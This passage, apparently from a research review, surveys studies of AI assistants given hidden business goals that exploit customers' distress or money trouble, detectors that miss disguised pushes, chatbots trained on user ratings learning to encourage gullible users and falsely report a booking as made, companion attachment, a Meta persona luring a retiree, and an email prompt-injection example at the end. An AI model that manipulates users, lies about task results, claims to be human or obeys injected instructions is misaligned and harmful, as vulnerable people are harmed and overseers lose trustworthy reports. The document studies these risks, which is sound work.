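4. They collected the replies, and two other language models labelled each one. A reply "pushed" if it steered the customer towards the goal, and "exploited" if it used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure.

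In one scenario, an airline offers a customer either a $420 refund or a travel voucher worth $150. The customer mentions being very short of money and asks the chat assistant which to choose. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher instead, "considering how tight things are right now". A customer who followed that advice would give up $270.

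The researchers tested four vulnerabilities: feeling too anxious to think clearly, being short of money, not understanding the subject, and having nobody to talk it through with. They wrote 540 scenarios in 12 areas of life, including insurance, travel and health, and tried them on 15 models. Of the 8,100 combinations of model and scenario, 7,745 passed the first step. The researchers collected 80 replies for each of those (four vulnerabilities × two versions of the message × five kinds of instruction × two replies), for a total of 619,600.

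To measure whether the goal makes a model target vulnerable customers, they compare two increases:

**targeting effect = (V<sub>goal</sub> − V<sub>none</sub>) − (C<sub>goal</sub> − C<sub>none</sub>)**

V is the share of replies that exploit the disclosure when the customer is vulnerable, and C is the same share for the matched control. The subscripts show whether the model had a goal. For example, if a goal raises exploitation from 4% to 20% for customers who are short of money, and from 3% to 9% for customers who are not, the increases are 16 and 6 percentage points, so the targeting effect is 10 points. This calculation, called a difference-in-differences, removes the effect the goal has on all customers and leaves the additional effect on vulnerable ones.

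Control customers can be exploited too. For example, an assistant might tell a customer who says money is no issue that they may as well buy the upgrade. A targeting effect of zero therefore means that a goal raised exploitation equally for both groups, not that vulnerable customers were safe.

### Distress and money trouble

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the goal. In the nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 13.9% of replies pushed it when no goal was given, compared with 54.1% when the goal was plainly stated. Twelve models also targeted distress or financial strain.

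The table gives average targeting effects in percentage points. The closed models are six from OpenAI and Google, available only through those companies' services. The customer never sees the goal in any column. The columns differ in whether the business also told the assistant to disguise the goal by writing like a neutral adviser.

| Customer's vulnerability | Open-weight, goal stated plainly | Open-weight, told to disguise it | Closed, goal stated plainly | Closed, told to disguise it |
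|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Short of money | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 14.9 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −6.8 | −1.5 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Financial strain is the most consistent target. When the researchers told the open-weight models to disguise the goal, the models pushed it only about half as often and stopped targeting distress, but their targeting of financial strain barely changed. An appeal to someone's budget can pass for neutral advice more easily than an appeal to their distress. Both kinds of targeting increased, to 11.6 points for distress and 15.8 for financial strain, when the system prompt promised the model a reward of 100 points for each customer who chose the option it was pushing and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

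Exploitation is much less common than pushing. The open-weight models did both in 9.1% of their replies across the no-goal and plain-goal conditions combined. Even if all of those replies had come from models with a goal, they would make up only about 18% of those models' replies. The assistants based most of their sales talk on the options themselves or on something other than what the customer had disclosed.

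Surprisingly, a hidden goal raised exploitation more for customers who claimed to know the subject than for those who admitted they didn't. One possible reason is that an assistant can flatter customers who claim expertise ("you clearly know what you're doing, so you can skip the inspection"), but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The overall effect of having nobody to ask was zero, but it combines two small effects in opposite directions. When the goal was to sell a costlier or faster option, open-weight models exploited isolated customers 2.7 points more than their controls. When the goal was to get the customer to skip some protection, such as a second opinion or an inspection, the models exploited isolated customers 1.5 points less. One model whose goal was to sell a $30-a-month support plan compared it to having a friendly expert on hand, and added that this could be comforting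 for someone with nobody nearby to ask.

The effects of the other two vulnerabilities depend much more on the type of goal. Distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points when the goal was to sell a costlier or faster option, but by only 1.7 points when it was to get the customer to skip a protection. Being short of money raised it by 5.7 points for the first type of goal and 12.7 points for the second. Target congruence predicts this pattern, because a quick solution appeals to someone who is anxious and a saving appeals to someone who is poor. Which customers are most exposed therefore depends partly on what the business wants to sell.

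The type of vulnerability also affects how much a customer stands to lose. An anxious customer mostly risks overpaying, while a poor one risks going without something they need. In one scenario, the model's goal was to get a patient to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four. It told a waiter who was short of money that the remaining pills were mostly an expensive precaution. But anxiety can also put a customer's health at risk. Another model, whose goal was to keep a customer with a head injury away from the emergency room, advised them to sleep it off at home because they felt so overwhelmed.

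### Some recent models don't target vulnerable customers

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception among the 15 models, pushing the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies when the goal was stated plainly, but did not target people who were short of money. Its targeting effect for them was −6.7 points, and −12.0 when the system prompt offered points for success. When its goal was to sell a $120 seat selection, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy it.

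Newer models are not always safer. The older GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the open-weight models, so OpenAI's models improved between generations. But Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the test, had some of the largest effects, at 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money. The business chooses which model runs its chat window, and customers usually can't see which one it is. A business that wanted to exploit its customers could choose one that would do so.

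Google's models also used their instructions to claim authority. When the system prompt described the goal as company policy, approved by management and the legal team, between 11% and 29% of Gemini replies passed some version of this on to the customer. One reply discouraged a patient from getting a second opinion before spinal surgery and cited the support of the medical and legal teams. The patient had said they felt calm, so the assistant gave dangerous advice even without a vulnerability to exploit.

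### Detectors miss more when the customer is vulnerable

A regulator or hosting platform would usually see the conversation but not the system prompt, so Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to distinguish sales pushes that exploit something a customer has disclosed from ordinary sales talk. The models were tested on equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The best detector was right 83% of the time when it read both the customer's message and the reply. Large general-purpose models without special training averaged at most 62%.

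Most of the errors involved vulnerable customers. The table shows the share of exploitative pushes that the best detector missed in replies from the closed models.

| Subject of the disclosure | Vulnerable customer | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 17.6% | 8.0% |
| Money | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| Knowledge | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Somebody to ask | 13.7% | 8.8% |

The researchers suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies use much the same words. "I know money is tight" can introduce either honest advice or a sales pitch, but an assistant has little reason to mention that money is not tight unless it is selling something. An auditor who relied on this detector would underestimate exploitation most among customers who are short of money, the group that models target most consistently.

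Detectors would perform worse in practice, because most replies are not exploitative. In a more realistic mix, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, the best-balanced detector caught about two-thirds of them, and about a third of its alarms were false. The chance that a detector ranked an exploitative push above an ordinary one also fell from 84% to 73% when the test used a vulnerability left out of the training data. Real customers mention bereavement, illness and divorce, none of which were in the training data.

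Telling whether the business ordered the push is even harder, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the assistant had instructions to disguise its goal, detectors trained on undisguised goals did little better than chance. Two human annotators read 50 such replies and correctly judged the source of the push in 56% and 66% of them. Unlike an ordinary customer, they knew that some of the assistants had goals. Detectors did much better when their training data included disguised goals, so this weakness may be fixable, at least for the kinds of disguise that auditors know about.

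The labels are a little uncertain. The two labelling models, and the two people who checked 300 replies by hand, agreed less often on whether a reply exploited the customer than on whether it pushed the goal. The scenarios were also invented, written in English, and limited to a single message and reply. Every customer disclosed either a vulnerability or its opposite, so the experiment didn't test whether disclosing nothing is safer.

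### Do people follow the advice?

No customers took part in that experiment, and measuring compliance requires human participants. In the formula for expected loss, the results are therefore relevant to how many attempts a person encounters, but not to the chance that they comply.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help the participant. The second had a hidden goal of earning points. It got 100 if the participant came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

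Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One option was best for the person described, and the other three were harmful in different ways. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

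| Share of decisions | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28% or 36% | 61% or 62% | 60% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

(Two cells have two figures because the article's abstract and its results section disagree. The higher figure is the abstract's. The gap between the groups is large either way.)

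These percentages are shares of decisions, and each person made three, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that 60% of people are susceptible. "Moved to a harmful option" also includes switches from one harmful option to another. Still, the hidden goal roughly doubled moves to harmful options in purchasing decisions and tripled them in decisions about emotional problems.

Few participants noticed the hidden goal. About 87% of those whose assistant had a hidden goal but no list of tactics called it helpful. When the researchers asked for general impressions of the purchase scenarios, 13% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The tactics made the ulterior motive easier to notice but did not clearly make the assistant more effective.

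Sabour and colleagues later published a version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2026). Its title replaces "manipulation" with "covertly misaligned AI advice" and "decision-making" with "preferences". The new wording is better because the trial measured stated preferences. Participants rated hypothetical options for an imaginary user and spent no money. According to Jiang and colleagues, the later version reports that a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

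### A larger trial in three countries

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In half of those conversations, the model was also told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

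This comparison is tougher than the one with a neutral assistant because the cards were also biased. It measures how much more a conversation with a biased AI influences people than a biased leaflet does. The percentages below come from the article's counts. The first three rows include only people who initially favored the side opposite the one promoted.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
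|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: gave up some of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had by far the largest effect in finance, where it also influenced how participants spent small amounts of money. Its effects on spending in the other two areas were small enough to be due to chance. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. But this is weak evidence that people are more resistant to manipulation on health. The cards for that topic were written as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive,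 so the AI had less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements, possibly because of its safety training.

The finance result measures influence, not harm. The AI promoted the safer fund to some participants, and those who switched to it may have been better off. King also warns that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

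In both trials, the hidden goal accounted for most of the AI's influence. In the policy studies, Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal, but the two versions changed about as many minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were slightly less likely to end with the person agreeing. That may be because the model applied more pressure to people who were already resisting, so this isn't evidence that pressure backfires.

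In tests of 15 models, assistants mentioned vulnerable customers' distress and money trouble when pushing a goal. If assistants with hidden goals influence customers mainly through one-sided information, these mentions may add little, and customers who disclosed nothing could be nearly as likely to comply. The mentions may instead work very well on the customers they target. Neither trial can distinguish these possibilities.

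Indian participants' results showed statistically significant differences from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to a next step, such as signing a petition, even though they were less likely to become more convinced of their initial view.

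These differences do not show that Indians are more susceptible to AI. Akbulut and colleagues combined the people who talked to the AI with the people who read cards before comparing countries, so the same difference would appear if Indian participants were just readier to sign petitions. The policies and the size of the bonuses also varied by country. The published comparisons don't compare the AI's advantage over the cards in each country, which would be needed to find out where the AI had more influence.

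### Which personal differences matter?

Sabour and colleagues come closest to an answer. Before the experiment, they recorded participants' age, sex, education, work, marital status, personality, self-esteem, social support and attitudes to AI. They then tested which of these predicted worse decisions.

In the purchase scenarios, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful moves. Harmful moves were scored −1 and beneficial ones +1, and people who were ten points lower on the self-esteem questionnaire scored about 0.2 lower, roughly a third of the hidden goal's effect. Unemployed people and people with more trust in AI also did worse, but those results could more easily be chance (p = 0.08 and 0.09). In the emotional scenarios, people who felt more bound by social norms and by a duty to return favours made better decisions. The article doesn't identify age, sex, education or social support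 as predictors in either type of scenario.

None of this is strong evidence. The analysis included at least 18 characteristics in each of the two areas, so about two would pass the usual significance test by chance. Two of the results the article highlights passed. The result for social norms (p = 0.008) is harder to dismiss than the one for self-esteem (p = 0.03). With a sample of 233, the analysis could also easily have missed a real effect of age or education.

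The analysis also pooled all three assistants, so it can show that people with low self-esteem made worse choices on average, including after talking to the neutral assistant, but not that a hidden goal affected them more than other people. To test susceptibility to manipulation, the published model would need to estimate whether the gap between the neutral and the manipulative assistant was larger for some people than for others, which it doesn't do.

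The Google DeepMind trial had far more participants. Researchers asked them about their AI skills and attitudes to AI, and in some studies about their financial literacy, appetite for risk or concern for their health. The article doesn't break down its results by any of these answers, or by age or education. The researchers plan to release the data, so others may be able to check for differences. But participants answered the questions after the experiment, when a pleasant conversation with the model could already have raised their trust in AI. Even this sample could detect only large differences. If the finance participants were split into a trusting half and a sceptical half, the AI's effect on switching funds would have to differ between the halves by roughly 15 percentage points to be detected reliably.

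This research largely leaves out the people whom assistants target most. Sabour and colleagues reasonably excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical illness, to avoid causing them distress, so their trial provides little evidence about people who are too anxious to think clearly. Participants also played an imaginary customer whose budget and needs the researchers had written, so nobody's own money troubles were at stake.

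A trial could fill much of this gap without great risk. Researchers could recruit some people who are short of money and some who aren't, let them describe their circumstances, and give them a real choice with small stakes, such as a $5 voucher or $10 in cash. They would let only half of the assistants that promote the voucher mention the person's finances. If poorer participants took the voucher more often only when the assistant brought up their finances, the exploitation that is so hard to spot with the detectors would be harming people.

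## Who is most at risk from AI companions and confidants?

A chatbot can work against its user even if no business has given it a hidden goal. Developers train their models on people's approval of replies, and some people approve of flattery or of encouragement to do something dangerous. Apps sold as companions carry this risk, and so do general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT when people confide in them.

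People in a mental health crisis probably face the most severe harm. Teenagers report many harmful encounters, and 13-year-olds report more than older teenagers. Isolated adults are slightly more likely than others to use a chatbot mainly for company, but it is unclear whether this makes them lonelier.

### Models can learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already gave mostly safe advice, and used other language models to play the users. They repeated three steps until the ratings stopped improving:

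1. The chatbot talked to the simulated users.
2. The users gave a thumbs up to conversations they especially liked and a thumbs down to those they especially disliked.
3. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users described a temptation to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. At first the model discouraged them. When the researchers had every user reward encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them and offer tips on how to do it.

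Real users would not all reward that, so Williams and colleagues made only some of their simulated users "gameable". These users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged them. The others made their own decisions and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the gameable users were not described as gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

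A simplified example shows why training produces this result. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of users, while one that tells the two groups apart and replies accordingly gets it from all of them. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying the 2%, which it can do from what users say about themselves.

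Some weaknesses depend on what users can see rather than on their personality. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and failed, but the user could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Any user would have been susceptible to that lie, however sceptical or cheerful.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so such tests would miss a chatbot that behaves badly with only a few people.

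The experiment used simulated users whom the researchers had written to be exploitable. The models are also small and more than two years old, and the largest is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any product on sale targets users this way. A more capable model should be better at identifying susceptible users, but its developer may also have better safeguards.

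### Harmful replies in real conversations

Real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated how vulnerable each user seemed and how far the conversation could distort their beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions.

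Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed delusions with words like "CONFIRMED" when users described glitches and coincidences as signs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. One person in crisis may have dozens of conversations, so the share of users could be quite different.

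Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development.

Users who seemed more vulnerable more often had conversations with potential for harm, and more often then showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with treating Claude as an authority and with emotional attachment to it. But the same model rated both the user's state and the danger from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation could have raised both ratings. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard for agreement on a four-level scale.

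In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs up more often than average. Williams and colleagues built the same condition into their simulation. A developer who trained on these ratings without correcting for this pattern would reward some of the wrong replies, though the ratings don't show that Claude learned to seek out users who would rate such conversations highly.

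### Do companions make people lonelier?

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner.

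People who used the chatbot mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. The difference was about as large as the one between single people and everyone else in the survey. The gap was wider among those who told the chatbot more about themselves.

The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they found an association but could not tell which came first. Unhappy people may be more likely to look for company. When the analysis included the size of people's social networks but left out how intensively they used chatbots, the gap was less than half as large.

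The paper's regression contradicts another Stanford HAI claim, that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to rely on. In the regression, intense use was associated with higher well-being, and the association was more than twice as strong among people with small social networks as among people with large ones. People with small networks had lower well-being overall, but using a chatbot for companionship neither widened nor narrowed that gap. The survey therefore supports a concern about people who use chatbots mainly for companionship, but not the claim that heavy use is worst for isolated people.

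Surveying the same people twice can help show whether heavy use or low well-being came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026). Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end, but there was a small indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who used it heavily at the end spent less time with other people and had lower well-being.

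That fits the idea that chatbots crowd out friends. But the last three measurements came from the same survey, so a person who became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants are also missing from the follow-up, and they may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

### Heavy users and what a trial can show

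Emotional reliance appears to be concentrated in a small group of users, according to OpenAI's usage data. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports automated checks of more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection, loneliness or seeking support. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed a given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth and, for a few people, in more than half of conversations, so an average across all users would barely reflect these people's use.

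OpenAI and MIT also ran a 28-day trial together, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

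In a four-week study, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Because participants chose how long to talk, this is only an association. On average, they were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but every group used a chatbot, so the improvement could have come from something else, such as the time of year.

The factors the researchers randomised had small effects. With time spent held constant, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

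Fang and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted worse outcomes. Previous users of companion apps became more dependent, as did older participants and those who trusted the chatbot more. People who form strong attachments, or who avoid their own emotions, became lonelier. These results are exploratory. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether these traits make people more susceptible to chatbots or whether, for example, people who avoid their emotions would have become lonelier that month anyway.

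### A chatbot's warmth can cause attachment

The best causal evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made a model more or less friendly by directly adjusting its internal calculations. At the friendliest setting, it joked, claimed feelings and took an interest in the user's life, while at the least friendly it was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five friendliness settings and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

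People found the friendlier models more engaging than the distant ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but only 4 by the twentieth. But people grew more attached over the month, and felt sadder when a conversation ended. This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the friendlier models.

The researchers counted how many people came to want the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. There was one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a friendly model instead of a distant one. When friendly models also discussed emotional topics, which is closest to how people use companions, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with distant models that discussed politics.

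This effect is causal, but the pattern is not a diagnosis. Someone could fit the pattern just by feeling a little sadder at each goodbye and finding the chats a little duller, with no harm to their life. The friendly models neither improved nor worsened well-being over the month. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

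Kirk and colleagues also found that talking about emotions increased reliance, whereas Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations were associated with less dependence. The two trials used different comparisons and questionnaires, so their results may not conflict, but they don't support a general rule that personal conversations are more dangerous.

Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of friendliness, and participants found the most effusive model off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level. Attachment therefore doesn't require an extravagant romantic persona, and ordinary assistants may produce it too.

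Some companions go further and make it hard to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or fear of missing out, which increased engagement. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to have emotional needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Kind people may be particularly susceptible to such appeals, which work by making users feel responsible for someone else.

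### Some users benefit

Most regular users of AI companions are not desperate. In a survey of 404 regular users reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. According to the report, research on the effects is mixed: some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect.

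Companions may help some people in serious distress. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* discusses a study in which 90% of students who used a companion app were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. It concludes that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. Neither studies like this nor the surveys of unhappy users can show what would have happened without the app. But someone in distress who has nobody to call at night may well be better off talking to a chatbot.

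The same work describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats. This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive by nature, though three weeks of assigned chats with a companion someone else chose may be quite unlike a relationship a person has built for themselves.

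The same person can also experience both the benefits and the harms. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of users' own chats, was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot gave the participant somewhere to talk but was also a reminder of being alone.

### Teenagers

The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 nationwide. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, 60% had used a conversational chatbot and 11% used one daily or almost daily. Among users, 85% used one for entertainment, 60% for friendship and 49% for emotional or mental health support. More than a third used one for romantic companionship.

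Many reported harmful encounters:

| What the chatbot did | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32% |
| Made them feel manipulated or pressured | 23% |
| Encouraged something unethical or illegal | 19% |
| Encouraged risky behaviour | 15% |
| Exposed them to messages about self-harm | 15% |
| Exposed them to messages about suicide | 13% |

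At least one of 13 such experiences was reported by 47%, but it is unclear whether that is 47% of all the teenagers or only of those who had used a chatbot. If it is all the teenagers, about 78% of chatbot users had a harmful encounter. If it is only the users, about 28% of all the teenagers did. Both results would be worrying, but the first would mean that chatbots are considerably riskier to use.

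Thirteen-year-olds reported most of these experiences more often than older teenagers, although they were about as likely to have used a chatbot. Something other than whether they use chatbots therefore seems to explain the age difference. Younger teenagers might choose different chatbots, have different conversations or interpret the same reply differently.

Boys, white teenagers and heterosexual teenagers also reported more harm. The last result surprised the researchers because earlier work showed higher online risks for LGBTQ+ teenagers. Some teenagers give joke answers in anonymous surveys, which could explain part of this pattern if young boys do so more often. However, "felt manipulated" leaves out anyone who was manipulated without noticing.

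The survey measures encounters with harmful messages, which count as attempts in the formula for expected loss. We don't know how many teenagers did what the chatbot suggested. The survey also provides no evidence that chatbots caused later harm, because it didn't follow the teenagers over time or compare them with similar teenagers who had no chatbot.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The case of a retired chef in New Jersey shows how exposure, susceptibility and a lack of effective guardians can combine. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case from chat transcripts and interviews with the family for the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

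Thongbue Wongbandue was 76. He had suffered a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. After that, his main social outlet apart from his wife and children was Facebook, where he often messaged friends in Thailand late at night. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

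On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot began to flirt. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romance. It said it had feelings for him, suggested that they meet, and gave him an address in New York. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it told him that it was.

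A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, next to a blue tick like those Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. Linda suspected that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She argued with him, put their daughter on the phone, took him on an errand, and hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop his father from leaving but persuaded him to put a tracking device in his jacket. That evening he hurried off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

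He had plenty of people looking out for him, and they recognised the danger that day, but they had no power to keep him at home. They didn't know about the chatbot until they looked at his phone the next day. A relative monitoring his bank account would have seen no suspicious payments, since the chatbot never asked for money.

The full transcript is only about a thousand words long. Hours of conversation are a reasonable measure of exposure for most companion users, but a few minutes were enough for someone who could no longer tell what he was talking to.

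Nothing suggests that the chatbot had singled him out. Four months later, it also flirted with a Reuters reporter and suggested a date at a real bar. Horwitz found that Meta's internal rules didn't prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. A chatbot that treats everyone the same can still do nearly all its harm to a few people, because most users know they can't meet it in person. Susceptible users are therefore in danger even without the targeting that Williams and colleagues studied, which adds to the risk.

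This case shows that cognitive impairment can make an AI companion dangerous very quickly, though one case can't show how often this happens. Researchers who study companions have examined cognitive impairment much less than loneliness.

### How the groups differ

Teenagers are probably the most exposed of the three groups, if exposure is measured by how many use chatbots for personal purposes. Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults before their trial and found that 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. They estimated that a 20-year-old had nearly twice the odds of a 50-year-old of having used AI this way.

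Isolation makes less difference to exposure than one might expect. In the Character.AI survey, people with clearly smaller social networks than average were only about three percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the platform. They also told the chatbot more about themselves, which gives it more information to use if it has learned to target people.

People in a mental health crisis are a small share of users but a large number of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites platform data showing possible signs of a crisis, such as psychosis or mania, in about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people. This doesn't mean ChatGPT caused these crises. But even a rare failure, such as agreeing with a delusion once in a thousand such conversations, would affect many people.

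Susceptibility is the hardest of the three to compare, since no experiment has tested teenagers, isolated adults and people in crisis with the same chatbot. The evidence is strongest for people in crisis, because Claude users who seemed more vulnerable more often showed signs of having acted on distorted beliefs. The Character.AI survey found no sign that companionship use affects well-being differently for isolated adults. The age pattern among teenagers could reflect either exposure or susceptibility.

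The severity of harm differs more clearly. An isolated adult who spends evenings with a chatbot may gradually lose contact with friends, a real loss but often a reversible one. For a teenager in crisis, or anyone with delusions or suicidal thoughts, a single bad conversation could contribute to a death. Horwitz mentions a lawsuit in which a Florida mother alleges that a Character.AI chatbot caused her 14-year-old son's suicide.

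These groups overlap, and the person at greatest risk may belong to all of them, as would a lonely 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts who talks to a chatbot every night. That teenager may also be among those who gain most from a chatbot that listens and steers them towards a person who can help. Trials have mostly measured average effects in the general population, and deliberately exposing people in crisis to a manipulative companion would be unethical. Researchers could instead randomly assign some people who already confide in a chatbot to a version with stronger safeguards, and count how many in each group get worse.

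## Who is most exposed when their own AI agent is compromised?

The attacker deceives the agent, not its owner, so exposure depends on how much text written by strangers the agent reads, and severity depends on what the owner has authorized it to do. By both measures, the most exposed people are probably well-paid professionals in rich countries who have used agents for a long time. There is good evidence that these attacks work in tests, but much less evidence about whom they have harmed.

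### How outsiders divert an agent

A language model reads its user's request and whatever it looks up as a single stream of text. Developers train models to treat only the request as an instruction, but this training sometimes fails, and the model acts on a sentence that a stranger wrote. Attackers can plant such sentences in web pages, emails, code comments, the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do, or reference material that the agent consults later.

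*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but these logs are too long and complicated for most people to check. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that a human supervisor may see only the final output, although the damage happened several steps earlier.

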